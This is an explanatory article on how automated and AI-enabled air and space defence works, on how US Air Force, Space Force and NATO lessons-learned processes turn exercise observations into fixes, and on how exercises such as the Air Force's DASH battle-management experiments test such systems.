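# Military doctrine for AI-enabled air and space defence: how lessons from exercises and combat change fielded systems

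## How automated air and space defence works, and what counts as a lesson

Air and space defence means finding, identifying and stopping hostile aircraft, missiles and drones, and protecting satellites. Most of the people who do it sit at screens, and software has done much of the work for decades. An older U.S. Army manual on Patriot, the American long-range missile system, describes it as the first fully automated, software-driven weapon in US air defence artillery (copy posted in 2016). Armed forces keep adjusting such fielded systems, meaning equipment and software that operational units already have. Crews report what went wrong in an exercise or in combat, analysts look for the cause, and somebody changes the equipment, the training or the doctrine. Doctrine is the set of officially endorsed principles that guide how forces fight but still require judgement to apply.

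Automated air and space defence uses two kinds of software, fixed rules and trained models, which fail in different ways. A fixed rule is an instruction written by a programmer, such as "raise an alert if the object is faster than this and heading for the base". To build a trained model, engineers collect thousands of labelled radar returns or images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers can correct a bad rule by rewriting it, but they usually correct a trained model by adding examples and training it again, because it has no equivalent line to rewrite. Real systems combine the two, so "AI-enabled" defence covers both.

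### One unknown track

Suppose an air base is running an exercise when its radar detects a small, low-flying object 12 kilometres away, approaching the runway at 90 kilometres an hour.

Detection comes first. The radar sends out pulses, and software applies a fixed rule, comparing the strength of each echo with a threshold. Lowering the threshold picks up more small drones but also more birds. Learned models help where the raw signal is messy, as with sound or video. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in acoustic sensor data, drone video and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and uses AI to analyse live video. At this stage the crew has little to look at and influences detection through settings it chose earlier, such as sensitivity and the sector to search.

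One echo is only a dot. Tracking software joins the dots into a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity. It predicts where the object should be at the next sweep, looks for an echo near that point, and corrects the estimate:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The object covers 100 metres between sweeps four seconds apart, so the software predicts a range of 11.90 kilometres. The radar measures 11.84. With a gain of 0.5, the new estimate is halfway between the two, at 11.87. A higher gain would make the estimate follow each echo more closely, including its errors. A lower gain would smooth the track but make it lag when the object turns. None of this needs machine learning. When two objects fly close together, the software can attach an echo to the wrong one. A "friendly" label can then move to an enemy, while the crew sees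 only a symbol with a number, a height and a speed.

The next step is to identify the object. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a field manual for air and missile defence, distinguishes two methods. Positive identification uses evidence from the object itself, such as its appearance, its radar reflection or its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query. Procedural identification compares its position, height and timing with the routes that commanders have assigned to friendly aircraft. Crews usually combine the two. Hostile criteria then define when a commander may declare a track an enemy. An aircraft may qualify if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to give a proper friendly code. A drone may qualify if it is watching friendly forces. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their trajectory is distinctive.

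Some of these criteria are harder to automate than others. Identifying an "attack posture" takes judgement. A check for a missing code is easy to program, but a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder also meets that criterion. Patriot nonetheless has both automatic and manual identification modes, according to the older U.S. Army manual. A learned classifier adds a guess with a score, such as "small fixed-wing drone, 0.83". The score is reliable only if about 83 of every 100 objects with that score are such drones. The operator checks the guess against flight plans, radio calls and the airspace map. In light to moderate combat, the U.S. Army lets one person handle both identification and fire control, so the person who labels the track may also decide whether to shoot.

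In the exercise, the object transmits no friendly identification code and flies outside every corridor on the software's map. The software proposes classifying it as hostile, and the operator accepts.

The next step is battle management, which matches threats with sensors and weapons. Fixed rules calculate which launchers can reach the object, how soon, and what it threatens, and the crew sees a ranked list with a recommended weapon. Interceptors are scarce and expensive, so a poor match is wasteful even when it hits. Firms now want to use machine learning for this step. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian for this purpose in July 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*), though an announced partnership is still some way from a fielded system.

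The crew then decides whether to fire. Guidance software steers the missile, but the crew still has orders to give, and two of them sound dangerously alike. "Hold fire" is the emergency order: crews stop shooting and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles in flight continue. The last step is assessment, when radar operators look for debris or a track that disappears, and the crew decides whether to shoot again. In this exercise the missile is simulated, and an umpire tells the crew that it has shot down the base's own survey drone, which was returning home.

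### Who may fire, and at what

Engagement authority is the right to order a weapon fired at a track. In American practice, the joint force commander, who directs all the services in a theatre, delegates it to an area air defence commander, usually the senior air officer, who can delegate it further to regions, sectors and single units. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on doctrine, lists the authorities to identify, commit and engage separately, and recommends delegating all three to the lowest practical level. For small drones and rockets that level can be very low, because the crew has no time to ask a higher commander for permission.

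Army officers command a Patriot battery, but the area air defence commander controls its fire. A battery trying to fix the cause of a wrong shot can therefore trace it to a rule that nobody in its own chain of command wrote. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but not responsibility.

Commanders also set a weapons control status, which is a standing limit on firing. The US statuses differ mainly in what they allow against an unidentified track.

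| Status | When units may fire | An unidentified drone |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on orders from proper higher authority | Leave it alone, unless it attacks or the order comes |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement | Leave it alone until somebody declares it hostile |
| Weapons free | At anything not positively identified as friendly | Units may engage |

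A commander can set a different status for each weapon, block of airspace or type of aircraft. Weapons tight is the normal status, and it depends entirely on correct identification. If software proposes "hostile" and a busy operator accepts every proposal, a friendly drone is hardly safer under weapons tight than under weapons free.

The "loop" terms describe the person's part in each shot. With a human in the loop, a person must approve every engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Patriot offers both, in its semiautomatic and automatic engagement modes. The order "engage hold" blocks an automatic shot at one chosen target. This is an on-the-loop veto, although crews use it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same object. Under what the U.S. Army calls decentralised control, a higher headquarters supervises its units in the same way, stepping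 in only by exception. In the same Army manual, "autonomous operations" means that a unit has lost contact with headquarters and its commander must decide alone, so the term does not refer to machine autonomy.

Officials do not always keep to these meanings. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US policy and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), categorises weapons mainly by the operator's role. The directive, as quoted by CSIS, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the same directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Both statements can be true only if "in the loop" includes the person who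 switched the weapon on.

The definition is in dispute. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that picks targets and directs weapons, as well as the munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends only tighter wording, because people already confuse the existing categories. The CSIS reading is more natural for air defence, because the launcher itself does not choose targets, and errors by both the crew and the software arise at earlier steps.

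### Space

Space defence follows the same chain, but with a larger gap between what the sensors record and what people need to know. Missile warning starts when infrared sensors on satellites detect a rocket's hot exhaust. Software has to distinguish that heat from fires, gas flares and sunlight on cloud, then estimate the launch point and heading. Once the motor burns out, there is no bright exhaust to follow, and radars or other satellites must take over tracking.

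Orbit tracking is slower work. Gravity makes a satellite's path predictable enough that radars and telescopes need to observe it only occasionally, and operators calculate its position between observations. They keep a catalogue of tens of thousands of objects this way. Analysts pay attention when an object turns up early, late or to one side of its predicted position. It may have manoeuvred, but a solar storm may also have increased the drag on it by making the upper atmosphere denser, or the last measurement may have been poor.

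The hardest judgement is why a satellite has stopped working. A jammer, a laser, an intruder in the ground station, a small piece of debris, a burst of radiation and a failed part can all cause the same loss of signal. Operators compare the satellite's last data with space weather, the movements of nearby objects, and earlier faults in satellites of the same design. Several explanations may remain possible for days. Operators seldom respond by firing a weapon. They can move the satellite, change frequency or switch to a backup, while governments decide whether to call the event an attack.

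In September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI to help with this. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to combine radar, satellite images, video and classified reports. According to Peck, the unit complained that existing tools are poor at telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats current. It wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two, and alerts with confidence scores that could go to an analyst, to a supervisor on the loop, or directly to another machine. The request doesn't show how well any such system would perform.

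### What a lesson can change

Back at the air base, the crew has shot down its own drone, and several different changes might prevent a repeat. They run roughly from the quickest to the slowest:

1. An operator setting. The crew switches identification of small drones from automatic to manual, perhaps within the hour.
2. A procedure. The unit orders each new shift to check the airspace map before it takes over.
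3. Software. Programmers add a warning when the map is out of date, test the new version and send it to every unit.
4. A trained model. Engineers gather recordings of the survey drone, retrain the classifier, and check that it still recognises everything it recognised before.
5. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom force may be used. The joint force commander approves a requirement for a second identification before anyone fires on a small drone near a friendly base.
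6. Doctrine. A service rewrites its principles on who identifies drones over its own airfields.

The order is only rough. The U.S. Army counts weapons control status among its rules of engagement, and a commander can change it in minutes, much faster than an engineer can retrain a model. Some forms of doctrine are also faster. The Air Force's advisory on air bases is not authoritative and lapses after two years, which lets the service publish guidance while it is still debating the principle. The Air Force's doctrine note on AI, announced in *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, has an appendix to help airmen judge whether an AI tool suits their task.

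American staffs use a different checklist, DOTMLPF-P: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* is meant to feed improvements into all eight. The checklist is a useful reminder that the solution may be to add an operator or improve the room, without changing the machine. But it is coarse about software, because a rewritten rule and a retrained model both count as "materiel", as trucks do, although they need quite different work.

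### When a lesson counts as learned

Picking the right change depends on knowing the cause, and military organisations use three terms to mark how far they have got. The first, in NATO's lessons learned handbook (2022), is the observation, a short factual account of what happened and how it differed from what people expected. At the air base it might read: "At 10.42 the crew identified our own survey drone as hostile and fired a simulated missile. The exercise plan expected them to recognise it." The handbook warns against including opinions such as "The classifier is no good", which in this case would also be wrong.

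Analysts replay the recordings and find that the classifier had correctly called the object a small fixed-wing drone. But the base had moved the drone's return corridor that morning, the software still held the previous day's map, and no one was assigned to load the new one. The analysts propose that each incoming shift load and check the map, and they name the base's air defence commander as the person who must decide. Retraining the model would have taken far longer and would not have updated the map. Once the analysts' headquarters endorses the proposal, it becomes a "lesson identified", which in NATO's usage requires a root cause, a proposed remedy and a named authority. American joint and Space Force texts tend to use "issue" or "best practice" instead.

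The commander gives the order and the shifts adopt it. Some weeks later the exercise staff move the corridor again without telling the crew, and this time the crew recognises the drone, so the base now has a lesson learned.

NATO's handbook gives two definitions of a lesson learned. The main text describes it as an improved capability or better performance, confirmed by a check "when necessary". The glossary, copied from the governing directive, requires only that somebody has approved the remedy and carried it out. Under the glossary's definition, the base could have counted the lesson as learned as early as the day the shifts began checking the map, even if crews had gone on shooting at their own drone. The main text's definition is better because only it requires anyone's performance to improve.

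## The official route from observation to lesson learned

The air base could correct its map-loading routine because its own commander could order the change. But no base commander can rewrite the software, which accepted the previous day's map without a warning and will do the same at every other base that uses it. Somebody therefore has to report the observation to a headquarters that can have the code rewritten.

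The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Lessons Learned Program* (2019) sets out four steps for turning an observation into a lesson learned: collection, validation, dissemination and resolution. This instruction still appears to be in force, because the policy directive above it, the Department of the Air Force's *Doctrine and Lessons Learned* (2023), cites the 2019 edition. The LeMay Center, the service's doctrine centre, runs the programme. The Space Force is in the same department but has its own instruction, *Space Force Lessons Learned Program* (2025), with the same four steps and different deadlines.

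### Submitting the observation

Any airman can submit an observation, usually by opening an account on the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, the Defense Department's common database, and typing it in. Australian, British and Canadian staff attached to American organisations can register too. Airmen without access can email a completed form to a higher headquarters.

The Air Force also sends staff to collect observations. *Assessing for Lethality*, an article by Prince in the service's magazine, describes this process at its large 2025 exercises in the Pacific. Lessons staff joined the planners months before the first aircraft took off, then watched the exercise and interviewed participants. Teams can also reconstruct an event afterwards, which is useful when nobody noticed at the time that the software had attached a label to the wrong track.

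NATO runs a separate database, the Lessons Learned Portal, and gives more help with the writing. NATO's form has five fields, which might read as follows for the drone.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Air defence software gives no warning of an out-of-date airspace map |
| Observation | The crew identified the base's own survey drone as hostile and fired a simulated missile at it. |
| Discussion | The base had moved the drone's corridor that morning. The software still held the previous day's map, so the drone appeared to be outside every friendly route. |
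| Conclusion | The software does not compare the date of its map with the date of the current airspace plan. |
| Recommendation | The headquarters responsible for the software should order a warning, and the programme office should add it. |

Writers also label each entry with details such as the exercise, date, classification and keywords so that others can find it. NATO's list of labels does not include the software version, so the writer should record it in the discussion, along with the operator's settings. Otherwise, an engineer who reads the report six months later may test a version in which the fault no longer appears.

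A reviewer then decides whether the entry goes any further. NATO's handbook gives four questions for this: whether the entry rests on facts, whether it describes the situation correctly, whether somebody has checked the portal for an existing solution, and whether the problem lies in the system and is more than one person's simple mistake. The first three are sensible, but the last is risky for automated defence, because a reviewer can't tell from a single report whether an error is one person's mistake or part of a wider problem. The operator at the air base accepted a wrong "hostile" proposal, and a reviewer in a hurry could call that a simple mistake and reject the entry. But if operators at many bases accept wrong proposals, the cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

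A US Air Force instruction requires commands to have observations and after-action reports in the database within 30 days of the event. An after-action report is the written account that a commander or exercise director submits. Another paragraph of the same instruction gives commanders 45 days, or 60 for reserve units, to send that report to higher headquarters. A report can therefore be late for the database before it is due at headquarters, so a careful unit will work to the shorter deadline. Both deadlines fall in the lowest of four waiver tiers, which requires the least senior approval. Commanders may also send an urgent observation at once, even during an exercise.

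The Space Force allows 45 days for observations. Its lessons teams then have until day 90 to release a report or a short bulletin.

### Keeping inspectors and safety investigators apart

Neither service lets a unit put its lessons staff in the same office as the inspector general, the safety staff, the historians or the evaluators who check crews against standards. The Air Force separates lessons staff from inspectors because lessons staff depend on people's cooperation and inspectors give a unit a "report card". An operator who accepted a false "hostile" label has good reason not to report it if the person reading the report can mark the crew down for it.

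The protection is weaker than it appears. The commander is responsible for submitting the after-action report, and an operator may worry more about the commander than about any inspector. Every registered user of the database can also read the report.

Separation also deprives the lessons staff of information. A safety office investigating the same event may hold interviews and recordings that they have never seen. Under the 2019 Air Force instruction, inspectors, safety staff and historians are asked to pass on their lessons "when possible". The department's 2023 directive made this mandatory ("shall"), but the Space Force's 2025 text only recommends it ("should"). The Air Force also bars inspectors, historians and standards evaluators from judging whether an observation is valid. This keeps graders out of that judgement, but it also excludes some of the people who know best how crews are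 supposed to use the equipment.

### Validation, duplicates and numbers

In the Air Force, an expert validates the observation. This may be an instructor, a staff officer, a commander or a member of the lessons office. The expert checks that the observation is accurate, relevant and complete, and goes back to the writer if it is not. The next step is to find the rules that apply and trace the cause to one or more items on the DOTMLPF-P checklist. The drone incident falls under training, because nobody had the job of loading the map, and materiel, because the software gave no warning. Once a specialist in the subject agrees, the observation becomes a lesson identified.

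The validator must also search for earlier reports of the same problem and link them by hand. This may be the most valuable step in the procedure for automated systems, because each crew sees one wrong label, and only linked reports from several bases can show that the same software produced them all. But crews tend to describe what they saw, often without knowing the cause. One base may file its report under "friendly drone engaged" and another under "corridor display wrong", and a search for either phrase will miss the other report.

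Lesson managers also remove complaints, personal attacks and unfocused entries from the database, which keeps it readable but could also remove reports of real faults. For example, "this thing keeps calling our own drones hostile" looks like a complaint, but it could be the tenth report of the same fault.

In the Space Force, the commander decides, with advice from experts, whether an observation is a valid lesson. Once the lessons office has the commander's agreement, the command works out whether it can make the change itself. If it can't, it forwards the lesson to the next headquarters up. This can be quick because the commander is close by, but it also means commanders judge reports about their own units.

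A bigger difference is that the Space Force programme concentrates on qualitative evidence from observations, questionnaires and interviews. Other offices, including the units that run tests and wargames, measure how well weapon systems perform. This division is understandable for a service of its size, and it helps the lessons staff keep their reports short and prompt. But it leaves the programme short of the measurements needed to assess a complaint about a machine's error rate.

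Suppose operators report that the software mislabelled six friendly tracks during an exercise. If it labelled 40 friendly tracks in all, it was wrong 15 per cent of the time and the crew should stop relying on it. If it labelled 4,000, the error rate was 0.15 per cent, which may be better than the crew could manage unaided. Interviews are a poor way to tell these cases apart, because people remember the six errors and not the thousands of correct labels. Space Force staff are supposed to refer such questions to their analysts, but the instruction has no step for adding the answer to the lesson. The Air Force lets its collectors mine data as well as interview people, so they can include the total number of labels from the start.

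### Who owns the fix

A validated lesson goes out to other units before anyone has fixed the problem. The LeMay Center's *Lessons Learned*, a short web summary of the programme, lists dissemination last, but the instruction places it before resolution and directs staff to send urgent lessons immediately to anyone the problem might affect. The instruction's order is better for a fault in fielded software, because every other base with the system can check its map the same day, long before a programmer changes the code.

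NATO's handbook urges writers not to over-classify, because a high classification stops people from sharing the lesson. Yet officers have a real reason to restrict a report on how an air defence system came to shoot at the wrong drone, because it also gives an enemy a hint about how to confuse the system.

Next, the lesson needs an owner, which the Air Force calls the office of primary responsibility. People can easily disagree about who should own a software lesson. The office that buys the system can call the crew's failure to load the map a training problem, and the training staff can reply that a well-designed system would have warned the crew. Both are right, so each can justify sending the lesson back.

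In the Air Force, lesson managers in the major commands, the large organisations just below service headquarters, first try to settle ownership disputes among themselves. If they can't, the LeMay Center decides. A dispute between lower units goes to their major command's lessons director and then, through the LeMay Center, to a steering group of generals. The Vice Chief of Staff, the service's second most senior officer, chairs the group and makes the final decision. The group has one regular meeting a year, so a dispute held for that meeting could wait most of a year.

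Problems that affect the whole service also reach the vice chief through a separate issue resolution process. According to Prince, lessons staff write background papers on the risk to the force and to the mission. Colonel Jeremy Smith, the programme's director, told the magazine that the staff brief senior leaders on progress every six months. In the Space Force, the main commands nominate service-wide issues, and the Vice Chief of Space Operations reviews and approves them.

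If Army batteries use the same software, the Air Force has to send the lesson to the Joint Staff. An Air Force headquarters that works for a regional command, such as the one for the Pacific, takes part in that command's lessons process as well as the Air Force's. Air defence crews often work for both a service and a regional command, so observations about the same drone can enter both processes.

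NATO divides the work more clearly, at least on paper. The originating authority, usually the headquarters where the observation began, endorses the lesson, meaning that it agrees but someone else must still decide. The tasking authority approves the lesson and commits the money and people. An action body does the work, following a written plan with milestones. Naming the tasking authority while the lesson is still under analysis raises the question of ownership early, whereas the American texts leave it until after validation.

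The Space Force instruction focuses its programme on "non-materiel solutions", such as better training or a new procedure. Software is materiel, so the programme is better suited to teaching crews to work around a software fault than to fixing it. A workaround is often the right first step, but it also gives everyone a reason to close the item while the fault remains. Smith, by contrast, lists acquisition (buying and upgrading equipment) among the places an Air Force solution can end up.

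### How an item closes

The three organisations close items in different ways, and only some of the endings involve a repair.

| | U.S. Air Force | U.S. Space Force | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the observation | A staff or operational expert | The commander, with expert advice | The originating authority |
| Time limit for entering it | 30 days | 45 days | No standard limit; the commander's guidance should give timescales |
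| How it can close without a fix | Somebody accepts the risk | Nobody takes it for three years | The tasking authority "notes" it |
| Check that the fix worked | No separate step, but staff review closed items periodically | No separate step | Validation, when necessary |

Accepting the risk can be a sound decision. If the air defence software is due for replacement next year, a new warning may not be worth months of programming, and a commander might reasonably rely on the shift's own map check until then. Accepting the risk is also more honest than leaving the item open with no intention of acting. But the Air Force instruction does not set how senior the person accepting the risk must be, or how often staff must review the decision. A decision made when the base flew one survey drone a week may still stand after it starts flying thirty a day.

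The Space Force calls a valid lesson that no unit takes on a "frustrated lesson". It stays active in the database for three years, and then the lessons office changes its status to "closed". This makes sense for a lesson about a fault in software that the service has since replaced, but a lesson about how operators behave, such as their habit of accepting every "hostile" proposal, still applies after the software changes. The rule also makes "closed" ambiguous, because anyone who counts closed items to judge the programme will count frustrated lessons along with problems that somebody fixed.

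NATO's "noted" has one advantage over either American ending: the tasking authority has to make a decision, record it and tell the originator. A frustrated lesson can lapse without anyone making a decision.

The terms in the last row of the table are easy to confuse. American staffs validate the observation before the fix, whereas NATO staffs validate the fix after they have made it. A NATO officer who hears that an American lesson is "validated" could easily conclude that the problem has been solved. The American joint programme, which covers all the services, checks the fix in a later phase called evaluation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the programme's five phases as discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Evaluation is the only phase with no counterpart among the four steps used by the Air Force and the Space Force.

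### Adding up the time

Most of the route has no deadline. To see the effect, suppose the base takes all the time it is allowed at each timed step, each untimed step takes a month, and the lesson just misses one of the half-yearly briefings. A month is a fair guess because the Air Force tells lesson managers to revisit any observation that has sat idle for more than 30 days.

| Day | What happens | Where the figure comes from |
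|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exercise ends | |
| 30 | The base enters the observation in the database | Air Force limit |
| 45 | The commander's report reaches higher headquarters | Air Force limit |
| 75 | An expert validates the observation | Assumed |
| 105 | Two commands agree on who owns the fix | Assumed |
| 288 | Senior leaders hear about it | Next half-yearly briefing |

These 288 days, or nine and a half months, can pass without anyone missing a deadline. The instruction sets time limits for less than a sixth of that period. The office that owns the software can start work before the briefing, and it may finish sooner if it has the money. If it needs a general to find the money, the programming, testing and delivery to each base come after the 288 days.

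The same procedure can also be fast. The base could file its report on the evening of the exercise, an expert could validate it within the week, and the lessons staff could warn every other base that same day. Most of the difference in speed comes from how soon people start the next task.

In the Space Force, an equivalent case might be software that matches a sensor reading to the wrong satellite. The squadron has 45 days to enter the observation, and the lessons team has 90 days to publish. If the commander validates the lesson on day 90 but no unit takes it on, the lessons office closes it without any change to the software on about day 1,185, more than three years after the exercise.

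No such total can be calculated for NATO, because its timescales depend on each commander's guidance. Staff may also have to repeat the analysis if the tasking authority rejects the proposed remedy or the remedy does not work. When the handbook was published in 2022, they needed help from the portal's managers even to move the entry back a step. The full process can be too slow during operations and exercises, according to the handbook, which includes a shorter version for those cases.

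### The shorter tactical route

Crews who need a new drill by next month have another way to get one. The U.S. Air Force instruction recognises that lower levels have their own channels for spreading lessons, such as the Tactics Review Board, where experienced operators of a system consider proposals for better ways to use it. One proposal might be that crews treat any "hostile" label on a small, slow drone near the runway as unconfirmed until they have checked the date of the map.

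This route is shorter mainly because approval comes from a lower level of command and does not require a vice chief. Under the Department of the Air Force directive, major commands are responsible for the Air Force's tactics, techniques and procedures, the detailed instructions for using particular equipment. In the Space Force, the commander of a delta, a unit that specialises in one mission such as missile warning, approves the tactical doctrine for that mission. The route can still be slow. Neither the instruction nor the directive sets a deadline for boards, so a proposal may have to wait for the next meeting.

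The Air Force has a separate instruction for developing tactics, and units may add their own programmes. The 480 ISRW, an intelligence wing, intends its improvement programme to supplement the tactics and lessons programmes, so an airman in the wing may have three channels for submitting an idea.

The base should send the new drill to the tactics board and the missing warning to the database, and each submission should mention the other. The board can teach crews to distrust a label, but it can't change the software so that it checks its map. If crews adopt the drill and nobody enters the original observation in the database, the next validator who searches for similar reports will find one fewer, and the fault will look rarer than it is.

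## Designing exercises and experiments that test automated defence

The air base discovered its out-of-date map by luck, because somebody moved the survey drone's corridor on the morning of the exercise and the drone came home while the crew was on watch. On most other days, the crew would have finished with a perfect score without finding the fault in its software. A good exercise designer relies less on luck by deciding beforehand what the crew and the machine will face and what will count as a failure.

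### Live, simulated or mixed

In a live exercise, the base's radar tracks real aircraft and also picks up birds, hills and rain, so the software has to work with the same messy echoes it would receive in war. But flying is expensive, nobody can repeat a flight exactly, and no one will fire a real missile at a friendly drone to see whether the crew notices in time. In a simulation, the designer can replay one approach a hundred times, changing a single detail each time, and no one is harmed if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. However, simulated echoes are based on a programmer's idea of how a drone looks on radar, so a classifier can do well on them and still do badly on real echoes.

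Mixed exercises use both real and simulated opponents, as in the missions Hunter (2022) describes in *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots*. An air defence staff could similarly add 40 simulated drones, more than most bases could fly, to the live radar picture, as long as no real launcher can receive a simulated track as a target.

The U.S. Air Force's best-known experiments with AI for battle management are simulations, partly for security reasons. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs them, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the real networks and performance data are classified. Certifying new software to use them might take months, so his team uses unclassified approximations.

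### What to put in the sky

If every track in an exercise is hostile, an operator who accepts every "hostile" proposal gets a perfect score, and so does software that labels everything hostile. The exercise therefore needs friendly aircraft, some with dead transponders or outside their corridors, and civilian traffic, such as an airliner off its route. It also needs friendly drones, because air defence crews will have to tell them from the enemy's. In December 2026 four of the US Air Force's new combat drones flew to Florida for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

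Jamming and lost data links need separate runs because jamming is often visible on the radar screen, whereas software that has lost a link may keep showing the last positions it received. At the air base, nobody noticed that a map was several hours old. Exercise staff can test for this by cutting the feed for ten minutes and timing how long the crew takes to notice.

The machine's own errors are the hardest thing to supply in an exercise, because good software makes few of them. If the software wrongly labels one friendly track in 200 as hostile, and an exercise shows the crew 100 friendly tracks, there is a 61 per cent chance that no wrong label appears. The crew then looks vigilant without having had anything to catch. The staff can plant errors, say eight false "hostile" labels spread over several shifts, but if they plant too many, operators will distrust everything and look more careful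 than they would be in war. The staff should also count the correct labels that the crew rejects, because an operator who rejects every label would catch all eight errors but also let a real attack through.

The Air Force's releases on the 2025 and 2026 experiments don't mention planted errors. The Air Force may have used some, but its published results can't show whether operators catch a wrong answer from the machine.

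### A crew without the software

To learn whether software helps, the staff needs to see how people do without it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of research in the field, briefly describes a fuller comparison of four kinds of team: people only, two people with an AI, one person with two AIs, and AI only. The AI-only team is worth including in air defence exercises. If it does as well as the mixed teams, the person approving each shot is adding nothing that the exercise can measure.

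The order of the runs also matters. If a crew works without the software on Monday and with it on Friday, part of any improvement will come from the week's practice. With 12 crews, the staff can have six start with the software and six without, then swap them. Each scenario should also be run both with and without the software, since one may be easier than another.

### Sixty clean runs

Designers should choose their measures before the first run, so that they are not tempted to search the results afterwards for whichever number improved. For air defence, these measures might be the share of friendly tracks the crew fires at, the share of real threats it misses, and the time from first detection to decision.

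They also need enough runs. Suppose the base simulates 60 raids, each including one friendly drone that the crew could mistake for an enemy, and the crew never fires at it. If the true rate of wrong engagements is p, the chance of getting 60 clean runs is

(1 − p)^60

If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the chance of sixty clean runs is about 30 per cent, so a clean record would not be surprising. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance drops to just under 5 per cent, the point at which statisticians conventionally stop treating a rate as plausible. Sixty clean runs are therefore still consistent with a true error rate of about 5 per cent. At that rate, a base that flew thirty drones a day could lose one or two of them daily.

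The shortcut, called the rule of three, is that after n runs without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np must be about 3.

| Clean runs | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut is rough here and gives 30%) |
| 60 | 5% |
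| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run counts only if the error could have happened in it. If only ten of the 60 raids included a friendly drone, the first line of the table applies. The runs must also be independent. Sixty replays of one approach with the same crew are closer to one test than to sixty, because a crew that recognised the drone the first time will probably recognise it again.

### The DASH experiments

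The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Programmers write an AI tool for one narrow decision and test it in simulated combat with battle managers, the officers and enlisted airmen who direct aircraft and weapons. The decisions come from a model that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A larger version in 2026, called MASH, combined three of the tools.

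| Experiment | Decision | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an object | 4 companies, 1 military team | American, Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits an identified target | 6 companies, 1 military team | American |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full plan, with supporting aircraft, fuel and routes | 6 companies, 1 military team | American, Canadian, British |
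| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team | U.S. Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against targets, and plans | Several companies; number not given | U.S. Air Force and Space Force |

These experiments test battle management, and only partly air defence. The DASH 2 scenario was an attack, although the available weapons included the U.S. Army's THAAD missile interceptors and Navy destroyers. The software also started from a target that somebody had already identified, so the experiment could not have revealed an identification error like the air base's.

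In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon gave the results in MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a reprint of the official release. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were "on par with human error", Cannon said, without giving either rate. Because everyone began without the software, practice may account for some of the gain, and the design can't separate its effect from the software's. It would be surprising, though, if practice accounted for all of a sevenfold gain.

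In DASH 2, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

Officials don't agree on how much faster the AI was. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, said that people took about 16 minutes to make three plans and the AI took roughly eight seconds to make ten. That makes the AI 120 times faster for the batch and 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the per-plan figure. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Claude's ten plans against three are also far fewer than 30 times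 more. The speakers were probably counting different things, perhaps the software's running time in one case and the whole team's time in another, but they did not define their terms.

Speed and quantity are the easy part. Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software could propose a weapon with an infrared seeker on a cloudy day, when the seeker might not detect the target. A battle manager in a hurry could easily miss that because the rest of the plan looks right. Claude blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

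The official release said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, someone has to find the 1,800 that are not. Even at 90 per cent, there are 600 to find.

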